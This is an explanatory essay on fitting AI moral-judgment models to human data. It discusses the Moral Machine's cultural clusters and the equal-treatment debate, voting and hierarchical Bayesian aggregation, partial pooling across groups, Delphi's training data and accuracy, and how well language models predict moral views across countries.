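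The effect of age was 0.49. Because exactly one group survives each age dilemma, this means visitors spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5%. The effect of staying on course was 0.06, meaning visitors favored it 53% to 47%.

These effects differ from the weights in the formula for group judgments because they depend on which dilemmas the researchers included. For most of the experiment, every age dilemma set a younger group against an older one. Awad and colleagues point out that giving equal representation to dilemmas between similar groups would halve the effect without changing anyone's values. An average effect also doesn't show how opinion is divided. The same average could result if everyone spared the younger group about three times in four, or if half of the visitors always spared it and the other half ignored age.

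### Strong preferences and a self-selected sample

Visitors' three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They only weakly favoured pedestrians over passengers. Among individual characters, they were most likely to spare a baby, a girl, a boy or a pregnant woman, and they spared a criminal slightly less often than a dog.

A survey about age, sex, education, income, politics and religion was completed by 492,921 visitors. None of these characteristics reversed the direction of any of the nine preferences. For instance, women and men both favoured women, although women did so more strongly. This is somewhat reassuring, since about 70% of the sample were men and most had been to college. For the United States, the researchers also reweighted the answers to match the census, and the strong preferences hardly changed. But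 reweighting assumes that people who played the game resemble demographically similar people who didn't.

The worldwide averages also depend on how much each country counts. Visitors from the United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France supplied a disproportionate share of the answers. Awad and colleagues consider counting all countries equally, so that Luxembourg matters as much as India, or weighting them by population. They think each option is justifiable and open to criticism. A developer who fits a model to "the world's" answers has therefore chosen a source population, even if only by leaving the answers unweighted.

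The preference for the young conflicts with rules that a German government commission proposed in 2017, which prohibit choosing victims by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues argue that governments need to know about the preference because they will have to explain their decision when a car kills a child to save an adult. The researchers don't conclude that the commission should defer to public opinion.

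### Three clusters of countries

To compare countries, Awad and colleagues took the 130 that had at least 100 respondents and computed the nine effects separately for each. They converted each effect into a standard score, the number of standard deviations a country lies above or below the average country. A clustering algorithm then started with each country as its own group and repeatedly merged the groups with the most similar scores. It produced three large clusters.

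The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin American countries, France and some territories with French influence. Language does not seem to explain the pattern. The same clusters appeared among people who looked only at the pictures without opening the written descriptions, and Spain falls in the Western cluster with Portugal rather than with Spanish-speaking Latin America.

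The preferences for sparing the young and people of high status are both much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also have an unusually strong preference for sparing women and the physically fit, but a weaker one for sparing humans over pets. The three clusters differ little in how much they favour pedestrians over passengers or people crossing legally over those crossing illegally.

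These differences are mostly in the size of the weights. Nearly every country favours women, for example, but by different amounts. Careless answering could produce a similar pattern on one factor, because people who click at random pull every effect towards zero. But it can't explain why Southern countries have stronger preferences than the others on some factors and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets.

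A difference in the size of a preference can still change what the car should do. If a child is crossing illegally and an elderly man is crossing legally, a model fitted to Western answers might spare the child. A model fitted to answers from the Eastern cluster, where age counts for less than in the West and obeying the law counts for about as much, could spare the man.

The clusters may make differences between countries look larger than they are. Standard scores weight every factor equally, so a factor on which countries barely differ counts as much as one on which they differ a lot. Two countries a standard deviation apart on a factor could differ by only a few percentage points.

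Awad and colleagues also measured each country's moral distance from the United States, meaning how far its nine preferences were from the American ones, and compared this with its cultural distance from the United States according to the World Values Survey. The rank correlation was 0.49. Culturally distant countries therefore tend to answer less like Americans, but the ranking by cultural distance accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the ranking by moral distance. A developer with a model fitted to American answers could use cultural distance to guess roughly where the model will do badly, but not to correct it.

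Preferences also correlate with other national characteristics, though the researchers do not claim to have found the causes. People in individualistic countries have a stronger preference for saving the larger number, while people in collectivistic countries have a weaker preference for saving the young. People in countries with higher incomes and stronger legal institutions are less inclined to spare pedestrians who cross illegally. People in countries with greater economic inequality have a stronger preference for saving people of high status.

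### Forced choices and equal treatment

Visitors to the Moral Machine cannot say that a car should ignore people's sex. Bigman and Gray (2020) argue in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the experiment therefore finds preferences for unequal treatment that people would reject if they could choose equal treatment.

In their main study, 2,352 people in the United States and Britain answered questions about general policy, such as whether cars should kill men to save women or the reverse. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to a version with only two options, while the others could also choose to treat both groups equally. Answers to the two-option version closely matched the Moral Machine results. In that version, 87.7% chose to save women, but 97.9% of the participants who could choose equal treatment did so.

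A second study checked whether people liked the third option just because it didn't mention killing. The researchers reworded it to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most participants still chose it for sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but for obeying the law, 53.1% wanted the car to favour people who did. In a third study, 89.9% preferred a car that considered only matters such as the number of lives to one that also considered age, sex and status.

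Awad and colleagues respond in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that visitors who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it themselves. If millions had done so, age would have come last among the nine factors instead of near the top. The high ranking shows that visitors used age, but not that they approve of using it. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equal treatment for children and elderly people. If 80% of visitors had ignored age, its effect could not have been larger than 0.20. Many visitors seem to have used a factor they would have rejected as a policy, unless they differed a great deal from Bigman and Gray's participants. Such a difference is hard to believe, because the two-option version gave nearly the same results as the website.

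The reply's criticism of the wording is stronger. "Treat equally" sounds pleasant and "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" does not, though both describe the same policy. Even the milder rewording in Bigman and Gray's second study lowered support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished answers from 585,531 visitors who used sliders to show how much each factor should matter. The middle position meant treating both groups equally. Most visitors did not choose the middle for species, number, age or obeying the law, which agrees with the main experiment. The middle was the most common position for sex, fitness, staying on course, the choice between pedestrians and passengers, and status. In the dilemmas, however, the same visitors had favoured people of high status.

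The sliders have a weakness too, because each one started roughly where the visitor's earlier choices suggested, and people tend not to move far from a starting point. But the two teams disagree less than the exchange suggests, and mainly about age. Both sets of results show that equal treatment is the most popular explicit answer for sex, fitness and status, and that many people think obeying the law should count.

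A value-learning model could therefore predict new forced choices very accurately and still recommend a policy that almost nobody wants. Bigman and Gray ask what would happen if the website made people choose between black and white victims. The answers might reveal a racial bias, but we wouldn't conclude that people want racist cars. Their participants were all American or British, so the studies can't show whether the strong Southern preference for sparing women would remain if people could choose equal treatment. A developer would also have to decide what equal treatment means. Paulo and Bigman argue that people can understand it in different ways, and propose the concept of impartiality instead. For example, a car that tosses a coin and a car that always stays on course both ignore their victims' sex, but they kill different people.

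### A vote among 1.3 million fitted models

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built a system that makes ethical choices for a self-driving car. They used 18,254,285 Moral Machine choices by 1,303,778 people, whom they call voters.

Their method starts with a separate model for each voter. It describes an outcome by a list x of 23 features, such as the number of girls it spares and whether they are crossing legally. Voter i has a list of weights βᵢ, and the value she places on an outcome varies randomly around βᵢ·x, the weighted sum of its features. The probability that she prefers outcome x to outcome z is:

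P(i prefers x to z) = Φ(βᵢ · (x − z))

The function Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 in nearly the same way as the logistic function σ. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the voter's actual choices most probable.

Next, the researchers average the weights of all the voters to get a single list, β̄. They do this in advance because running 1.3 million models would take too long when a car is about to crash. When a dilemma arises, the system applies a voting rule to the preferences that β̄ implies.

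One such rule is the Borda count. If there are m options, each voter gives m − 1 points to her favourite, m − 2 to the next and so on down to 0, and the option with the most points wins. Suppose three voters rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Then A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B wins although most voters rank A first. If C becomes unavailable, A beats B by 3 points to 2. It would be odd for a car's choice between A and B to depend on whether C is available, when no voter ranks C first.

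Noothigattu and colleagues prove that this can't happen in their system. The preferences implied by a single list of weights are orderly enough that the outcome with the highest value of β̄·x wins under the Borda count. It also wins, or at least ties, under any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for rising in someone's ranking. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) later showed that many efficient rules exist for models of this kind. In practice, the car computes one total for each outcome and picks the outcome with the largest, without counting votes.

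Averaging weights gives more influence to people with strong preferences than a vote would. If 60% of voters each give an outcome a total of 1.5 and 40% each give it −3, the average is −0.3 and the system rejects it. A Borda count of the individual models would accept it, with about 56% of the vote. When the researchers compared the two methods on 3,000 test cases, the winners matched in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten.

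These figures show that the averaged model summarizes the voters' models well, but not that either matches the voters' own judgments. The researchers could not check that directly, because nobody knows how the 1.3 million people would have voted on the test cases.

The individual models are probably inaccurate, since each voter answered only about 14 dilemmas and each model has 23 weights to estimate. In a simulation with 20 features and known weights, models fitted to 30 answers per voter picked the right winner 74.6% of the time, and models fitted to 100 answers did so 88.2% of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel out when they average over many people. Averaging should cancel random mistakes, but not a bias that most voters share, such as favouring people of high status in a forced choice.

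Averaging the voters' weights hides cultural differences, because the average mostly reflects the countries with the most voters. Since each voter has a separate model, a developer who wants a system for Japan can avoid this by averaging only the Japanese voters' weights. This is impossible for a population that supplied no voters.

Noothigattu and colleagues also mention a related project with a food charity in Pittsburgh, in which some of them took part. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, who judged which organisations should get donated food. Many of them answered up to 100 questions, and models fitted to their answers predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. The developer had little need for transfer, since the people who answered were largely those the system would serve.

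### Individual weights around a group norm

Kim and colleagues deal with the shortage of answers per person by assuming that members of a group resemble one another. Their model of a single choice is close to the one above. What they add is an account of where the weights come from:

wᵢ ~ Normal(w_g, Σ_g)

The weights wᵢ of person i are a random draw from a normal distribution around the group norm w_g. The matrix Σ_g describes how much members differ on each feature and how their weights on different features are correlated. For example, if people who care a lot about sparing babies usually also care about sparing pregnant women, learning one of a person's weights helps predict the other.

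This is a hierarchical Bayesian model. "Hierarchical" refers to the two levels, individuals and their group, and "Bayesian" means that the method starts with assumptions about the unknown quantities, called priors, and revises them in the light of the data. The revised probabilities follow the rule:

P(w, w_g, Σ_g | answers) ∝ P(answers | w) · P(w | w_g, Σ_g) · P(w_g) · P(Σ_g)

The right side is large when the individual weights w explain the answers well, when they are plausible for members of a group with this norm and this much variation, and when the norm and variation fit the priors. The estimate for someone who has answered only a few dilemmas is therefore close to the group norm, but after many answers it depends mainly on her own. For example, the researchers estimated a norm for Denmark from 99 people, who had each answered 13 dilemmas.

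To test the model, Kim and colleagues took 10,000 people who had completed a session and drew samples of 4 to 128 of them. They fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. They compared it with three simpler models:

| Model | What it leaves out | Effect of adding people |
|---|---|---|
| One weight per character, shared by everyone | Abstract features, individual differences | Accuracy improves |
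| One weight per abstract feature, shared by everyone | Individual differences | Accuracy improves |
| Separate weights for each person | The group | No improvement |
| Hierarchical model | | Accuracy improves consistently |

The model with separate weights doesn't improve because it can't use one person's answers to predict another's. The researchers attribute the hierarchical model's advantage over this model to its group level, and its advantage over the models with shared weights to individual differences. The hierarchical model also fits how long people took to decide. In a sample of 1,727 Americans, people answered more slowly when the model gave the two options nearly equal chances.

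Researchers still choose the list of features. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, propose improving such lists by using a more complex model's predictions of Moral Machine choices to refine a simpler model that people can interpret. This could reveal features that matter to the people in the data, but not features that matter only to people outside it.

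The test does not measure transfer between cultures, because Kim and colleagues treated all the people in a sample as members of one group. The model's prior for the norm also makes it unsuitable for a new group as it stands:

w_g ~ Normal(0, Σ_g)

Before the model is fitted to any answers from a country, its best guess for every weight is zero, so it predicts that people there are indifferent between saving one person and saving five. Answers from other countries, such as Denmark, don't change this prediction. The model also uses the same matrix, Σ_g, for both how far individuals stray from their group's norm and how far that norm is likely to be from zero. But there's no reason a country whose citizens disagree with one another should also be unusual among countries.

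### Partial pooling across groups

A developer can fix this by adding a level for groups. In the simplest version, with only one weight, each group's norm is a draw from a distribution of norms:

w_g ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

Here μ is the average norm across groups, and τ² is the between-group variance, which measures how much norms differ between groups. The developer can then use partial pooling, which estimates a group's weights from both its own data and other groups' data, with the balance depending on how much data the group has.

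Imagine that people rate how much more it matters to save a child than an elderly person. The average norm μ is 2 and the between-group variance is 0.25. Within any group, individual answers vary around the norm with a variance v of 4. The developer collects n answers from the target population, and their mean is ȳ. If the distributions are normal, the best estimate is:

estimate = μ + k(ȳ − μ), where k = nτ² / (nτ² + v)

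With sixteen answers, k is 16 × 0.25 / (16 × 0.25 + 4), or one half. If the target's own mean is 1, the estimate is 1.5, halfway between the prior and that mean. A mean of sixteen answers has a variance of 4/16, or 0.25, the same as the variance between groups, so the sixteen answers and the knowledge of other groups are equally good guides to the target's norm.

| Answers from the target | k | Estimate | Standard deviation of the error |
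|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 20% | 1.8 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.35 |
| 64 | 80% | 1.2 | 0.22 |
| 144 | 90% | 1.1 | 0.16 |

Pooling helps most when there are few answers. With four answers, the target's own mean would have a typical error of 1.0, more than twice the 0.45 in the table. With 144 answers, the two methods are almost equally accurate. Moral Machine answers are choices rather than ratings, so a real model needs a numerical approximation in place of this formula, but it combines the information in the same way.

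The method improves estimates on average across many groups, but it may make them worse for unusual groups. If a group's true norm were 0.5, its estimate from sixteen answers would average 1.25, because the method would treat much of the group's real difference as random variation. A small community with distinctive values could answer every question carefully and still get a system that behaves too much like everyone else's.

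### Why one group can't reveal how much groups differ

The value of k depends on both the between-group variance and the number of answers. With the same sixteen answers, the estimate would be 1.96 if the variance were 0.01 and 1.06 if it were 4. If the developer has no answers from the target, the standard deviation of the error is τ, which is 0.1 for the smaller variance and 2 for the larger.

A developer can't determine which of these is right using data from a single source population. If that population's norm is 2, its answers would be the same whether other groups' norms were all close to 2 or ranged from −10 to 10. Collecting more answers from the same population doesn't help. The country with the most respondents in the Moral Machine clusters had 448,125, enough to estimate its average preferences almost perfectly, but a million more wouldn't show how much other countries differ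 from it.

The mean of the source population's answers has a normal distribution around μ with variance τ² + v/n, so there is only one observed mean from which to estimate two unknowns, μ and τ². A method that picks the values that make the data most probable will set μ to the observed mean and τ² to zero, implying that all groups are identical. A Bayesian method that starts with no information about μ does better, but its final distribution for τ² is exactly the prior the developer chose.

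The error margins of a model fitted to one group therefore apply only to that group. They can be very narrow even when the model is badly wrong about people elsewhere. Disagreement within the group is not a reliable guide to how much countries differ, because the relationship between the two varies by issue. In the surveys about killing, differences between countries made up a much larger share of the variance for abortion than for suicide.

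The number of groups matters more for this purpose than the number of people. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for τ as a multiple of the estimate, assuming the groups' norms are a random sample from a normal distribution and the developer knows each one exactly.

| Number of groups | 95% interval for τ |
|---|---|
| 1 | No estimate possible |
| 2 | 0.45 to 32 times the estimate |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 times |
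| 130 | 0.89 to 1.14 times |

So a developer who can collect 1,600 answers would do better to ask 160 people in each of ten groups than 1,600 people in one. In the example above, 160 answers would reduce the error variance of each group's mean to 0.025, a tenth of the between-group variance.

The Moral Machine's 130 countries are a good start, but they provide less information than 130 independent groups would, because countries in the same cluster tend to answer alike. We also can't use them to estimate how much groups differ on factors the dilemmas left out, such as whether the victims were the respondent's own relatives. The variance between countries, measured among internet users, may be much too small to account for a community like the Yali, whose fear of revenge few visitors to the website share.

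## Delphi, a moral judgment model trained on American annotators

Unlike the Moral Machine, which has data from 130 countries on only one kind of car accident, Delphi covers almost any everyday situation that someone can describe in a sentence. Its data come mostly from one country. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle put Delphi online in October 2021, and the public sent it more than four million queries. It answered "it's rude" to "ignoring a phone call from my friend", but "it's reasonable" when the friend was someone "with whom I just had a fight".

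In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) say they wanted to describe moral judgments, not prescribe them. They took the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 asking many people to judge many cases and looking for patterns in their verdicts. The researchers chose not to program moral principles into the system because philosophers disagree about which principles are right, and they thought it inappropriate for scientists alone to choose them.

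### The Commonsense Norm Bank

The researchers trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million examples that they compiled from five existing datasets.

| Dataset | Contents | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Rules of thumb about everyday situations | 1,449,134 | 87% |
| Moral Stories | Stories with a moral and an immoral action | 144,000 | 9% |
| Scruples | Pairs of actions to compare | 28,296 | 2% |
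| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Online posts, some of them offensive | 28,242 | 2% |
| ETHICS | Clear-cut everyday cases | 20,948 | 1% |

The Norm Bank contains far fewer than 1.7 million separate human judgments. Social Chemistry contains about 292,000 rules of thumb, so each one supplies about five examples on average. A program turned the rule "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into the false statement "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and paired it with the answer "no, it is kind". The researchers also turned statements into questions and varied the grammar and punctuation. Moral Stories starts from Social Chemistry's rules too, so about 95% of the Norm Bank depends on that one dataset.

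Social Chemistry's situations come from two Reddit forums, the advice column Dear Abby, and a collection of short stories. In one of the forums, people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. Crowdworkers, who do small tasks online for pay, then wrote the rules. The source population therefore influenced both which situations the data cover and the verdicts on them. Someone in a Yali village might want to know whether a death obliges him to take revenge, a question that probably rarely appears in Dear Abby.

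The ETHICS cases are narrower still, because divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment were deliberately left out. These are among the subjects on which survey answers differ most between countries.

### Who the annotators were

An early version of the 2021 Delphi paper described the moral judgments in its sources as diverse. In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), Talat and colleagues point out that this could mean that the annotators held different moral views, that they came from different backgrounds, or just that the examples covered many topics. They found no evidence in the paper that the annotators' backgrounds varied, and they note that all the datasets rely on Reddit to some degree.

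The Delphi team later agreed that the annotators were a narrow group. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, describe them as mainly "educated, white crowdworkers in the US". This description is secondhand, because the team had no access to the original annotators and relied on what the five datasets' creators had reported.

### How the researchers trained Delphi

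Delphi began as T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters. Several members of the Delphi team had earlier helped train a version of T5-11B, called UNICORN, to answer common-sense questions, such as what happens when somebody touches a live wire. Jiang and colleagues then trained UNICORN on the Norm Bank for about 72 hours to produce Delphi.

Delphi performs three kinds of task. In free-form mode, the model labels a situation good, bad or discretionary (up to the individual) and adds a short phrase such as "it's dangerous". In yes/no mode, it predicts whether society in general would agree with a moral claim, such as "we should not pay women and men equally". In the third task, which the researchers did not intend for ordinary use, it picks the more acceptable of two actions.

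Unlike the models fitted to Moral Machine answers, Delphi has no list of weighted features, so it has to infer what matters from the wording. Its outputs were "it's wrong" for killing a bear, "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" for killing a bear to please a child. The researchers wrote 259 situations of this kind, adding or changing the context step by step, and Delphi judged 88.7% of them correctly. This is good evidence that it generalises to new situations, but not that it generalises to new people.

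### What 92.8% accuracy measures

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi correctly judged 92.8% of examples held out of its training. This figure appears to be the average of two scores: crowdworkers found 91.2% of its written answers plausible in free-form mode and 94.3% in yes/no mode. Three crowdworkers checked each answer, and the majority decided. When classifying examples as good, bad or discretionary, Delphi matched the original label 80.4% of the time, compared with 40.6% for always choosing the most common label.

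Researchers tested Delphi on examples held back from training to find out whether it had learned something general or just memorised its training data. These examples had the same origins as the training data, so the test can't detect differences between the source population and other people.

Suppose that people in a target population would give the opposite verdict on a share d of the test questions. Let a be the model's accuracy for the source population, and assume that each question has two possible answers and that the model errs equally often on disputed and undisputed questions. Its accuracy for the target population is then:

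a(1 − d) + (1 − a)d

The first term covers undisputed questions that the model gets right. The second covers disputed questions that it gets wrong for the source population and so happens to get right for the target.

| Questions with opposite verdicts (d) | Target accuracy if a = 92.8% | Target accuracy if a = 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| 10% | 84.2% | 89.2% |
| 30% | 67.1% | 69.6% |
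| 60% | 41.4% | 40.2% |

The researchers measured a, but their data contain no information about d. A better model of the source population is also not much better for a target population that often disagrees. If d is 30%, raising a from 92.8% to 99% adds only 2.5 points, and if d is above 50%, it makes the model worse. (A very low score would still be a warning, since a model that can't understand the questions will probably fail everywhere.)

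Even a test with answers from the target population could mislead if it used the Norm Bank's questions, because many of them are about acts such as helping a friend, for which d is probably close to zero in most countries. A model could do well on these questions and still be wrong about abortion, on which most Swedes disagree with most Indonesians.

When trained on 0.1% of the examples, or about 1,400, Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 93.2% when trained on the full set. A developer might therefore need only a few thousand answers to fit a fairly good model to another population. But the questions Delphi answered correctly after so little training presumably include the easy ones, and a model may need far more data to learn those on which populations disagree.

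### Kissing in Vietnam and eating with the left hand in India

Jiang and colleagues gave a few examples of how Delphi handled other cultures. Delphi returned "normal" for greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek in France and "rude" for doing so in Vietnam, which they count as a success. It returned "it is normal" for eating with the left hand in India or Sri Lanka, where people consider it unclean and offensive. They conclude that Delphi has some cultural awareness, but that this awareness doesn't extend systematically to the whole world.

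We would expect an error like the left-hand one when only the target population draws a distinction, since crowdworkers in the United States had little reason to write a rule about which hand people eat with.

The examples are too few to show how often such errors happen. The team also took the correct answers from online etiquette guides rather than asking people in Vietnam, India or Sri Lanka. A model can learn from such guides, or from Americans who have read them, that kissing is rude in Vietnam without learning how Vietnamese people weigh rudeness against, say, affection for a relative. It can also use what it knows about a country only if the user mentions it, and a woman in Colombo who asks whether she may eat with her left hand is unlikely to add that she is in Sri Lanka.

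According to the 2025 paper, Delphi agrees less well with people in some cultures, such as those of non-English-speaking countries. For stronger evidence, the paper cites *NLPositionality*, a 2023 study by Santy and colleagues of biases in datasets and models.

The team ran a much larger test of bias against groups of people, including foreigners. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 identities to make about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi failed to affirm the right in 1.3% of all statements, 6.1% of those about socioeconomic groups and 3.0% of those about people from particular continents. The overall rate fell to 0.2% when the researchers changed "have" to "should have", so some of the failures may have been answers about which rights people actually enjoy. The test covers Delphi's judgments of statements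 about people from places such as North Korea or Africa, so it can't show whether Delphi would agree with those people's own judgments.

### From description to prescription

Talat and colleagues object that averaging annotators' verdicts turns a description into a prescription. If 60% of annotators call an act wrong and 40% call it acceptable, an accurate description would report both figures. A model that outputs the most probable label gives "it's wrong" every time, which hides the disagreement and whose opinion it was. Someone deciding what to do will naturally take that answer as advice. Talat and colleagues therefore treat Delphi as a model of normative ethics, which concerns what people ought to do, and regard it as an inconsistent one.

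Losing the percentages also matters for transfer. If 60% of people in one country and 95% in another call an act wrong, perfectly accurate models of the two countries would give the same answer. Differences in permissiveness wouldn't show up until they were large enough to change the majority, and then the answer would reverse.

The Delphi team replies that the Norm Bank represents what particular participants judged, and that the team doesn't endorse those judgments as correct. They think theorists and society at large should debate whether a later system ought to give people moral advice. They also say Delphi isn't ready to be an authority on everyday decisions.

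This is a fair account of what the researchers intended, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, which is about how the system's outputs look to users. "It's wrong" reads as a moral verdict, however the paper describes it, and the public took it as one. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors soon got Delphi to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocide answers, and within days the website had a disclaimer, followed by terms that users had to accept. A disclaimer helps, but an output such as "most of our American annotators would call this rude" would have answered the objection more directly.

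The team's changes to Delphi also went beyond describing people's moral judgments. For Delphi+, they chose 78,131 queries from the public website and had at least three annotators check Delphi's answer to each. Many of these queries were about gender, race or other identities. This reduced failures on the human rights test from 1.3% to 0.7%. Another version, Delphi-Hybrid, combines Delphi's predictions with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". It was 3.7 points more accurate on difficult, morally charged queries but 2 points less accurate on the Norm Bank.

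These seem like sensible changes. However, if the annotators did deny some right to homeless people, a model that predicted this would be describing them accurately. To call that prediction an error, the researchers need a standard of what is right that doesn't come from the annotators. They acknowledge this and argue, following Rawls's later work, that principles of justice should correct common opinion where it is prejudiced. But then somebody has to choose the principles, which learning from examples was supposed to avoid.

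Jiang and colleagues also respond to a broader objection, which they attribute to Talat and colleagues, that moral views vary too much to be built into machines. They argue that research in law, anthropology, psychology and philosophy has found important similarities between moral systems, citing as an example the study of trolley problems in 42 countries. But people in those countries ranked the cases in the same order while differing in how acceptable they found them. The study therefore supports learning moral distinctions from one population better than it supports learning verdicts, which are what Delphi produces.

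### The moral principles behind Delphi's answers

In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), Fraser and colleagues investigated whether Delphi had learned any general principles from its examples. They looked for the moral theory that best fitted its answers, rather than measuring how often it agreed with people. They gave it standard morality questionnaires and found that, despite some inconsistencies, its answers tended to reflect principles associated with the demographic groups that had annotated its data.

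If that is right, the source population influences more than the model's judgments about individual customs. A developer could correct the answer about eating with the left hand by adding one rule, but would have to change many answers if the model generally put, say, individual choice ahead of duty to family.

Such principles are hard to identify. For example, Delphi rated running over one person to save four as more acceptable than running over four to save one. Nearly everyone would agree, whether or not they only count deaths. Pairs such as Switch and Footbridge, where the number of deaths stays the same, would be more informative.

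### Systems that followed Delphi

Several research teams reused Delphi inside other systems. In 2022, Ammanabrolu and colleagues used it to steer software agents away from harmful actions in text-based games, and Kim and colleagues used it to make chatbots' replies safer. The Delphi team trained it to detect hate speech and to choose more considerate continuations for stories. American crowdworkers' verdicts affect all of these systems, and users may never learn where those verdicts came from.

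*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen et al., 2024) addresses the multiple values, rights and duties that bear on a situation, whereas Delphi gives a single verdict. This could help a user whose society weighs the same considerations differently, provided the system includes the ones that matter there.

In their original paper, Jiang and colleagues suggested a more direct solution, training separate models on judgments from particular countries or languages and comparing them. They did not try this with Delphi. In 2025 they were still calling for data from broader populations. By then, many people were asking moral questions of general-purpose chatbots, which learn from text written all over the world.

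## How well language models predict moral views in other countries

A general-purpose language model learns by predicting the next word in a very large collection of text. Much of that text is in English, but the rest spans dozens of other languages, so it reflects far more societies than the judgments of Delphi's annotators did. If breadth of data is what matters, these models should predict moral views in other countries better than a model fitted to one population. Researchers have tested them against international surveys and the Moral Machine answers, and the results depend a great deal on the task.

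A language model may accurately estimate how many Egyptians consider euthanasia justifiable, yet give an answer quite different from the most common Egyptian view when an Egyptian asks, in Arabic, whether euthanasia is ever justified. The second answer is the model's default, which is what it outputs when nobody specifies whose view to give. People who ask an assistant for advice usually get the default, so a test of how accurately it estimates a country's views can make it look better suited to that country than it is.

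### Correlation and spread

Researchers often compare a model's scores with survey averages by computing Pearson's correlation. If s_c is the survey score of country c, m_c is the model's score for that country, and s̄ and m̄ are the averages over all countries, the correlation is:

r = Σ (s_c − s̄)(m_c − m̄) / √[Σ (s_c − s̄)² · Σ (m_c − m̄)²]

The correlation r equals 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Adding the same amount to all the model's scores, or dividing them all by ten, doesn't change r. So r can't be used to detect compression, which is a model's tendency to understate differences between groups. To detect it, we can calculate the relative spread, which is the standard deviation of the model's scores divided by that of the survey scores.

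The scores in the next table are invented and run from −1 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable).

| | Country A | Country B | Country C | Correlation | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | −0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 | | |
| Model 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Model 2 | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.00 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

Model 1's scores correlate perfectly with the survey, but the differences between countries are only a quarter of their real size, and the model puts country A on the accepting side although people there mostly condemn the act. A developer could correct the scores with survey answers from just two of the countries, since multiplying each score by 4 and subtracting 0.8 recovers all three survey scores. Model 2's scores have exactly the right spread but are assigned to the wrong countries, and no adjustment of this kind would fix them.

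Some compression is reasonable because a forecaster who knows little about a country should guess close to the average, just as partial pooling pulls the estimate for a group with few answers toward the average. If her guesses are as accurate as her information allows, their relative spread equals the correlation r. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, her predictions should vary half as much as the survey scores. A model with a relative spread well below r understates differences it could have predicted, and one with a relative spread above r exaggerates them.

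### Predictions for named countries

In *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (2023), Ramezani and Xu tested English-language models against the World Values Survey and a Pew survey. The models predicted norms across countries less accurately than earlier work had found for English-speaking norms. Training them further on the survey answers improved their predictions across countries but worsened their estimates of English-speaking norms.

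Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, applied a similar method to about 20 models. They gave each model pairs of sentences such as "People in Egypt believe divorce is ethical" and "People in Egypt believe divorce is unethical", and computed:

Δ = log p(approving sentence) − log p(condemning sentence)

If a model gives the approving sentence twice the probability of the disapproving one, Δ is about 0.69. The researchers averaged Δ over five pairs of moral words and rescaled it to run from −1 to 1. These probabilities weren't available for OpenAI's models, so the researchers asked those models for a number between −1 and 1 instead. They compared the results with the World Values Survey of 2017 to 2020, which covers 19 behaviours in 55 countries, and with a 2013 Pew survey, which covers eight behaviours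 in 39 countries.

| Model | Year of release | Correlation, World Values Survey | Correlation, Pew |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | −0.33 | −0.60 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 2024 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, instruction-tuned | 2024 | 0.04 | −0.04 |

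Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good responses, tends to improve the match. Llama 3.3 is a large exception. The three OpenAI models answered a different kind of question from the rest, which may partly explain their higher correlations.

These correlations may be a poor measure of how well the models predict cultural differences, because they seem to pool all combinations of country and behaviour. Suppose two countries both give stealing a score of −0.9, while one scores divorce at −0.2 and the other at 0.2. A model that outputs −0.9 for stealing and 0 for divorce, whichever country the prompt names, has a pooled correlation of 0.95. It has learned that people object more to stealing than to divorce, but nothing about how the two countries differ. Calculating a separate correlation across countries for each behaviour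 would avoid this problem.

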